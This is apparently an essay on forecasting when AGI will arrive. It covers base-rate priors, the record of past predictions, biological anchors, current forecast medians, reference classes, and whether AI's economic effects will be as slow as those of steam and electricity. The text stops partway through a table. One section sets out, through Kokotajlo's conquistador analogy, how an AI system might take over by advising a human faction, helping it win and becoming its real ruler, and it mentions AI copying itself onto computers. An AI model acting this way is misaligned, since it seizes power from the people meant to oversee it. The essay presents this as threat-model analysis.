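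Davidson's third version defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He judged that five doublings of computing power were equal to one doubling of all past research. He also had to guess how much companies would spend. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 7 per cent if the largest training run by then cost \$100 million, and 13 per cent if it cost \$100 billion. He raised his central estimate to 15 per cent after giving weight to versions in which trials count only from when computers became powerful enough to compare with the brain.

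His cautious assumption about spending was far too low. Training runs passed \$100 million within about three years, and by 2025 the largest used more than a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3, the largest run when he wrote. Most of the growth that the cautious version spread over 16 years happened in five. Counted this way, AI has had many more failed trials since 2020 than it would if trials were counted by calendar year, but it will also have many more trials in the next ten years if spending keeps rising.

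Davidson combined the three versions, allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI at about 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) adds that his probability reaches 10 per cent in about 2044.

### What the isolated forecaster doesn't know

This method ignores what AI can already do. Davidson lists this among its weaknesses and accepts that, for some people, how close AI has come to AGI is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were clearly far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low, because the method takes no account of programs that can do a day's worth of a software engineer's work.

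Davidson meant his figure only as a starting point. One can update it with such evidence by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is near than if it is not. With *p* at 1/300, the odds of AGI within ten years are 10 to 369. Someone who thinks today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away would raise the odds to 100 to 369, a probability of 21 per cent. Someone who thinks current methods are about to stall might use a factor of one and stay at 2.6 per cent, while someone who uses a factor of 50 ends up at 58 per cent. All three accept the same base rate and disagree only about how to interpret recent progress.

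Another objection is that building AGI is not a series of identical attempts. A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. The objection is fair for 1956, when AGI was much less likely than it was a few decades later. But Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete ten steps in order, with the same overall chance of success in the first century. After about 50 years, the two versions' yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about *p*.

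### The record of AI forecasts

Many people think the history of AGI forecasts shows that today's forecasts are too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) read the early predictions in their original context and found that the optimism was real but is often exaggerated. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machine intelligence would grow explosively in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

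Minsky may never have made the most quoted prediction about AGI. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the article was careless with facts, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. I find this only partly convincing, because Simon argued that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, and they could do so even if machines were better at everything.

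A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture of expectations at the time than the famous quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. Most therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early, but only about a quarter had the optimism the period is known for. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about selling programs with narrow expertise, and Muehlhauser found little sign that experts then expected human-level AI soon.

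*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the largest collection of AI predictions. Of the 257 predictions in its database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most commonly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is suspicious because it is soon enough to be exciting but far enough away that the forecaster will probably not have to answer for it. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

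Their best-known result, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

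| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. People who chose to work on AGI were the most optimistic, which you would expect even if they knew no more than the others. The collection is also a poor sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions in a cleaned version came from a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, the earliest AI scientists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

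I think these failures count less against a forecast made today than they seem to. Until AGI arrives, the only predictions of its date that we can mark as right or wrong are those that were too early. Someone who said in 1972 that it would take a century has not yet been proved wrong. Every prediction that has come due will therefore be a failure until AGI appears, whether that is in 2030 or 2130. The record is good evidence that several brilliant people were badly overconfident about the problem they were working on, but it can't show that forecasters as a whole expect AGI too soon.

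A better reason to distrust the predictions is that they barely changed for decades. According to AI Impacts, older and newer predictions had fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest. This is weak evidence that new information had little effect on them. Recent predictions have changed much more. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in the largest survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that forecasts on the site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025.

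### Anchors in biology

Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* summarises a later study of famous cases, which concluded that explicit models do better than expert judgment. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model now has enough of a track record to check.

Cotra's anchors are estimates of how much computation it would take to train AGI. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so by the age of 30 it has done about 10²⁴. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals did about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She gave each of several anchors a weight, then projected when AI developers would have enough computation, counting both extra hardware and more efficient algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

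*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, argues that Cotra was right about the strange part, that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but wrong about an ordinary-looking part, the rate at which algorithms would improve. She came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and later estimates put the figure at about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate makes training 14 times as efficient and the second 59,000 times.

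Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative system, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a simple, well-defined test than they would on broad abilities. Alexander thinks the opposite, because by 2012 researchers had already found many of the easy improvements on tasks like AlexNet's, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra said she had spent less time on her estimate than on any other main part of the model.

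Including smaller errors in the same direction, the forecast was for effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needs a trillion times as much as was available in 2020, reaching that amount would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. In 2023 Davidson updated Cotra's model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which gave a median arrival date of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

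Alexander finds this encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that looks prescient. But AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing Cotra's date with what other forecasters now believe. The evidence shows that one of her inputs was wrong, but not that 2030 is right, and the model is so sensitive that slower progress in algorithms would delay its date by years. Cotra's published range was also too narrow. Her forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median, partly because it used single numbers for important quantities that were uncertain.

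One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argues, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter notes that she later moved her estimate to 2040, in the same direction as general opinion, and attributed the change more to thinking and conversation than to events. Alexander replies that she had little freedom to choose the rate because there was only one relevant study to use. But she had much more freedom in choosing and weighting the anchors, which his reply doesn't address.

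Those anchors depended on some distant historical analogies. To judge how far AI fell short of the brain, Cotra compared other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that AI was probably a few hundred times less efficient than the brain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. This seems a serious problem to me, because AI algorithms have improved enormously since 2000, and an estimate that would have stayed the same throughout can't have measured how far they fell short of the brain.

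### Slower than one forecast, faster than another

People can now check some recent forecasts of AI milestones narrower than AGI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Across this and three other benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on its newer panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

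*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. In early 2026, Alexander and his co-authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, though most of the others were roughly on schedule. If that pace continued, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

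These results are compatible because progress can be faster than one forecast and slower than another. Suppose AI scores 20 per cent on a test, and the forecasts for a year later are 35 per cent from experts and 80 per cent in the scenario. If the actual score is 60 per cent, the experts were too cautious and the scenario was too bold. The grading of *AI 2027* is a good reason not to conclude from the experts' record alone that the boldest forecast is the safest.

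Neither result is strong evidence about when AGI will arrive. People who misjudge benchmarks can still be right about how long AGI will take. The grading also covers only the scenario's opening months, so the most disputed part of the forecast, in which AI is supposed to accelerate its own development, is still untested.

### The dates people give now

The newest figures still span decades, and much of the spread comes from what each source counts as AGI.

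| Source | What counts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a version of the Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a long, adversarial Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
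| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |

The institute's dates, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), assume that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that only an 80 per cent chance. Including the other 20 per cent, the date by which AGI is more likely than not must be later than 2050. The institute's standard is also much harder to meet than Metaculus's, since an AI system could assemble the car and pass every exam yet still be worse than a good barrister or architect.

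Early dates are now common even among people who build detailed models. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power in the 2030s, and note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. They think the case for earlier dates is stronger because several independent methods have moved in the same direction. I give that argument less weight because the methods are not very independent. The people who answer surveys, bet in markets and choose a model's inputs all see the same new systems and read each other's forecasts.

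Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. If one expert says 2035 and another says 2065, the median is 2050, but they would give opposite advice to anyone deciding what to do in the next ten years.

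## Which part of history is AI most like?

Two people can agree about what AI systems do today and still expect opposite futures, because they compare AI with different parts of history. Someone who compares it with electricity expects decades of gradual change, while someone who compares it with the Spanish landing in Mexico expects a short struggle that humans lose.

### One case, many classes

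Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises when people can classify the same event in several ways and its probability depends on the classification. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who runs marathons and has a heart condition will die within ten years. Among marathon runners his age, 2 per cent die within ten years, but among people with his condition, 30 per cent do. Both base rates are correct, and he belongs to both classes.

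The insurer needs the rate among marathon runners who have the condition. If nobody has collected it, the insurer can't work it out from the other two figures. It could be 1 per cent if running protects people with weak hearts, or 60 per cent if it strains them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither of these classes lies inside the other, so the insurer can't use his rule to choose between them. For AGI, the narrowest class is AGI itself, which has no past members.

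Hájek argues that this problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to expect, though many philosophers thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to some description, because then the insurer's two figures don't contradict each other. But the insurer still has to set one premium, and Hájek concedes that choosing which description to use is still a problem.

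*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who predicts many cases at once. An insurer with a million customers can compare its predictions with the deaths in many overlapping groups and adjust the predictions until they are about right for each group. The same tools can't establish the correct probability for one customer, and someone forecasting AGI has only one case to predict.

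The table shows what people typically infer from six classes that might include AI.

| Reference class | Speed | Control | Distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Decades between invention and large effects | People and institutions adapt as they go | Spreads unevenly across firms and countries |
| The farming and industrial revolutions | The whole economy moves to much faster growth | Nobody directs the change, but people still make the decisions | Early adopters gain most, then others copy them |
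| The evolution of humans | Very fast compared with earlier evolution | Other species lose any say in their future | One species dominates |
| Conquest by technologically stronger outsiders | A few years | Local rulers lose control despite greater numbers | A small group and its allies take over |
| Nuclear weapons | A sudden jump after a few years of intense work | Governments control the weapons, with some close calls | A few states hold most of it |
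| Overpromised technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology | Little happens for decades | No new problem arises | Hardly changes |

Some of these classes are better than others, because people can already check some of what they imply. Sceptics like the comparison with nanotechnology partly because some of the same people were excited about both. Yudkowsky, at about 20, expected Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by 2010. But engineers never built even a poor version of Drexler's molecular machine, whereas AI systems already do paid work. The comparison is now better evidence that enthusiasts get dates wrong than that AI will fail.

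The comparison with human evolution is harder to dismiss. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans went to the Moon, and chimpanzees survive largely because humans let them. Some people infer that a modest improvement in AI could produce an enormous jump in its abilities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their failure to develop it is weak evidence about AI. AI companies try to make every system useful, so weaker systems should provide much of the benefit before stronger ones arrive. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it is less reassuring about whether humans could control AI, since humans would dominate chimpanzees just as completely if human abilities had grown smoothly.

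### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which reference class to use for AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI system might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

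Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains and of humans, and with the shifts to farming and industry from his earlier work on growth. He expected another such transition to speed up all parts of the economy together. Britain industrialised first, but other countries copied its machines, bought its goods and caught up. Hanson thought AI would likewise need a vast amount of detailed knowledge, which many teams would build up and trade with one another.

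Yudkowsky thought AI fell outside this class because it could improve itself. Natural selection produced the human brain, but the brain did not improve natural selection. Farming and industry gave inventors more food and better tools but did not change their brains. An AI system that could redesign itself would become a better designer, which would let it improve itself further. Yudkowsky thought this might happen inside one project, too quickly for anyone else to copy it.

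Hanson replied that people had long used tools to make better tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people with all kinds of mental work, including building the tools. In 1968 Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His ideas were excellent, but his team didn't get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky could answer that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work and people still did the rest. The debate depends on how much of AI research AI could do without people, and on how quickly rivals could copy the results. Neither Engelbart nor the growth transitions can settle the debate, because no earlier tool has done all the work of improving itself.

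Developments since 2008 don't fully match either man's expectations. As Hanson expected, several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and their systems needed enormous amounts of human knowledge. But the systems learned a wide range of abilities by one general method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a market in separately built parts. Yudkowsky, however, had expected progress to depend more on understanding intelligence and less on huge computers than it has.

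### When "outside view" ends the discussion

Hanson warned in 2008 that people with inside knowledge like to show it off, and that they would make excuses for treating AI as an exception. Yudkowsky objected in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that the warning discouraged people from considering further evidence by making it seem vain to do so.

The experiments that support the outside view involve tasks like homework. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished similar tasks. Yudkowsky accepts that a forecaster should ignore such a student's reasons for optimism, because each essay is much like the earlier ones. But Hanson's growth transitions are few, span hundreds of millions of years and differ greatly from one another, so the success of the outside view with essays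 is not a reason to ignore other evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". Another blogger had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and then expecting things to go on as before would look foolish. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged to the class that fitted. He preferred to reason about causes, even if this gave only weak and vague predictions.

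In the comments, Hanson protested that he had written far more about AI than one projection and had never tried to stop the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to stop discussion, but stood by his complaint about that post. Hanson's more important point was that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He argued that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions, just as "growth transition" is, and that people should ask how well each has worked in earlier predictions. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, because poor concepts make reasoning about causes unreliable.

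But someone's choice of class can also hide a conclusion they have already reached. When Hanson said that past contacts were the obvious guide to meeting aliens, Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extend the trend of contact becoming more peaceful as technology improved. Yudkowsky thought Hanson relied on much the same trend in expecting AI systems to trade with people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, was once enthusiastic about the outside view after studying research on superforecasters. His *Taboo "Outside View"* responds to someone who claimed that people must use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's power) because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

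He also complains that people now use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of strange conclusions and loose analogies. Most of these have much less evidence behind them than forecasts from a class of very similar cases. He advises people to drop the term and name the method they are using. This is sensible because the methods fail differently. A trend can stop, experts can copy one another, and an analogy can leave out the feature that matters.

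### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo has also proposed a historical analogy for an AI takeover, which he summarises in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020). He was arguing against the idea that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He gives three precedents:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In 1521 he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people.
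- Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, and the Spanish entered the Inca capital a year later.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized Goa, Malacca and other ports in order to control trade across the Indian Ocean.

All three began with a tiny share of their opponents' resources, and Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico. They also fought their own side, and Cortés had to defeat an army that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks their weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico. In his view, the Europeans also had more experience of conquest, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. An AI system with a similar advantage might not need miraculous technology. It could advise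 one human faction, help it win, and gradually become the real ruler.

Many readers objected that disease explained much of the Spanish conquerors' success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac during the war. An epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that it can't have reduced the American empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent. If an empire starts 10,000 times as strong as the invaders, a 90 per cent loss still leaves it 1,000 times as strong. His critics answered that strength does not fall in proportion to population, because an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and then it can hardly fight. They are right in general, although most of the population loss in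 Mexico came after 1521.

For a while Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped this qualification after reading three long histories. The qualification seems worth keeping, since both American conquests took place amid epidemics or soon after a civil war. Afonso's success was different because he took ports rather than empires. He also failed to capture Aden in 1513, so merchants could still send spices through the Red Sea.

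Another difficulty is that, by Kokotajlo's estimate, 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. A large coalition defeated the Aztecs, and the Spaniards in it ended up in control, so it is misleading to say that 500 people defeated millions. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his point that a small group can use other people's strength. It also makes the precedent more worrying, because an AI system could gain power from people who thought it was helping them against their rivals.

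Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases, arguing partly that there were not many failed attempts. But some notable attempts did fail. In 1517 Maya warriors drove off Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Spanish did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force sometimes takes over, which is enough to refute the idea he was attacking, but estimating how often this happens would require counting all such expeditions.

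Historians also disagree about how large the technological gap was. The Spanish had horses, steel and guns, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked. If this advantage was overwhelming, the precedents apply only to an AI system with an equally large lead. AI may be easier to stop than the conquistadors were, because people build it and may be able to switch it off. It may also be harder to stop, because an AI system could copy itself onto any suitable computer it controlled, while Cortés had to wait for ships to bring more soldiers.

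### Do analogies improve forecasts?

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested whether experts can forecast well by analogy. They gave the experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The experts saw three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, and the researchers later checked which was closest to what actually happened.

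Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others followed a procedure:

1. Describe as many similar past cases as possible.
2. List how each case resembles the conflict and how it differs.
3. Rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10.
4. Say which of the possible outcomes best matches what happened in each case.

Green and Armstrong then made the forecast themselves by taking the outcome of the highest-rated case. The table gives average accuracy across the eight conflicts.

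| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled only one case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more cases | 44 | 56% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The procedure seems to help partly by stopping people from ignoring their own evidence. In 22 instances, experts' predictions conflicted with the cases they had listed. Only 25 per cent of these predictions were right, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy.

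This evidence is encouraging but limited. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the procedure did worse than unaided judgment on the nurses' dispute. The experts were not randomly assigned to a method, so those who could recall several cases may also have known more about the conflict in other ways. Later trials by other researchers, mostly with people who had only moderate expertise, have had mixed results.

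The results are less encouraging for AI than the 60 per cent figure suggests. Pay disputes and takeovers are common, and many of the experts had lived through similar ones, but nobody alive has experienced the industrial revolution or the conquest of Mexico. When Green and Armstrong's experts relied on cases they knew only from other people's accounts, they were right 37 per cent of the time, not far above chance.

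A structured procedure also can't correct a biased description of the problem. Green and Armstrong later applied theirs to climate change and asked for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The word "alarm" can lead people to think of false alarms. Similarly, asking which past "hype" AI resembles can lead people to think of failed technologies, while replacing "hype" with "revolution" can lead them to think of successful ones.

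### Comparing features instead of whole cases

Comparing specific features can reduce this problem. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) criticise "gestalt" analogies, such as calling AI the new printing press, which don't specify what the two technologies have in common. The comparison could be about how widely text spreads, who loses authority or how fast culture changes, and each suggests a different lesson.

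They recommend asking where in human life a technology acts, what principle it works on, and what mechanism carries out that principle. For example, a book's index and a language model both help people find information, but an index points to a source, whereas a language model produces an answer from patterns in its training text. A card catalogue and a search engine share the index's principle of sending the reader to a source, but they use different mechanisms.

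Qadri and colleagues then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. The printing press made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, which was a structural consequence. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes who protected the reformers. The distinction is useful for forecasting because structural consequences should be easier to predict.

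The method can be applied to the claim that governments could control AI as they have controlled nuclear weapons.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Partly, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed |
| Making another one | Needs more uranium or plutonium | Needs only a copy of a file and a computer to run it on | No |
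| Ordinary uses | Almost none for the bomb itself | Many, often with the same system | No, because restrictions cost users much more |
| Detection | Instruments can pick up most test explosions from far away | Training looks much like other work in a data centre | Only weakly |
| Who decides to use it | People | People, but perhaps also the system | No |

The need for uranium or plutonium is structural, and it gave governments something to inspect and restrict. The number of countries with nuclear weapons is contingent, since many more could have built them. The comparison therefore gives some support to controlling the supply of chips, but much less to the hope that only a few governments will control AI, because a trained system's files are easy to copy.

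Someone still has to decide which features to compare, so the method doesn't remove the reference class problem. But it makes the choice visible, and a critic can dispute one row without rejecting the whole comparison. Critics can also dispute which features are structural and which are contingent, as Qadri and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the difficulty of tracing how a language model reached an answer as structural, but accept that it might partly reflect a failure to invest in ways of understanding these models. The method is harder to apply to AGI, whose mechanism may differ from that of today's language models. And unlike Green and Armstrong's procedure, it hasn't been tested to see whether it improves forecasts.

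### How much of the disagreement is about history?

Fisher and Severini divide people who debate AI's future into "transformationalists", who think AGI is on the way and will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Views within each camp vary in strength. Vinge considered the transformation inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden is more skeptical of long-range forecasts in general.

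Much of the disagreement is about whether innovation will overcome obstacles faster than new ones appear. If it does, progress accelerates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if obstacles appear faster, progress stagnates. People who know the same facts about AI can hold any of these views because they draw different conclusions from the history of other technologies.

The clearest example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. Modis thinks that progress follows S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies do this, but believes each gives way to a faster one, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The early part of an S-curve can't settle the matter. On the standard S-curve,

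growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of its initial value, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is still 90 per cent. A forecaster could easily miss a slowdown this small given ordinary variation in the data. The ceiling is also hard to estimate. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

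Some of the disagreement about AI has little to do with history. Whether only living things can be intelligent is a question for philosophy and biology. Hanson and Yudkowsky would both count as transformationalists, but they disagreed mainly about how an AI system might improve itself. Researchers can learn more about that by studying AI systems.

Surveys of experts also involve a choice of historical comparison. Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's historical arguments and relied on surveys instead, although many of the experts surveyed may have absorbed those arguments. A forecaster who uses a survey's median date relies on whatever comparisons the respondents had in mind, usually without knowing what they were.

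## Will AI change the economy as slowly as steam and electricity did?

Economists who compare AI with steam power or electricity usually expect its effects to be slow, because both took decades to raise productivity much. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added most to British growth between 1850 and 1870. American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI's largest effects would come around 2060 if it takes as long as electricity did, or after 2100 if it takes as long as steam.

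The main reply is that people had to do the work that caused those delays, such as redesigning factories, whereas AI might do such work itself. Whether this reply is good depends on what delayed steam and electricity.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt

Before electricity, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

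The first factories to install electric motors replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. This made sense because the mill could use cheap power from a dam upriver and had to alter only one part of a system that its managers understood. But a large factory without a cheap source of electricity could usually turn its shafts for less with steam.

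The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them and stop one section without stopping the rest. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so companies could build lighter, single-storey factories. An old factory could not get most of these benefits just by buying motors.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David thought someone in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

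The gains were large when they came. By Devine's figures, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 87 per cent in the forty years to 1919 and by another 72 per cent in the next ten. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Those industries had more in common than electricity, though, and David and Wright explicitly reject a purely technological explanation of the surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a stronger reason to save labour. Power also became much cheaper as regional companies built large generating stations, which they could do partly because they had escaped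 regulation by individual towns.

Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Some manufacturers were already building plants with better systems in the late 1890s. David and Wright think most of the others waited because their old factories still worked and were not worth replacing. A brilliant adviser in 1900 might have designed the factory of 1925, but could not have made it profitable to replace a sound building. Even very capable AI would face some delays of this kind. But a law firm or a software company has no factory to rebuild, so it may be able to reorganise much sooner than a cotton mill could.

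### What steam added to British growth

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam contributed each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He added two things together, the growth in the amount of steam equipment and the improvement in its efficiency, and weighted each by its importance in the economy:

contribution = income share × growth of equipment per worker + output share × growth in efficiency

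Between 1850 and 1870, railway equipment per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year and earned 2.1 per cent of national income, which added 0.12 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Railways also became 3.5 per cent more efficient each year and made up 4 per cent of output, which added another 0.14 points. Steam engines in mines and factories added 0.12 more, for a total of 0.38.

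| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
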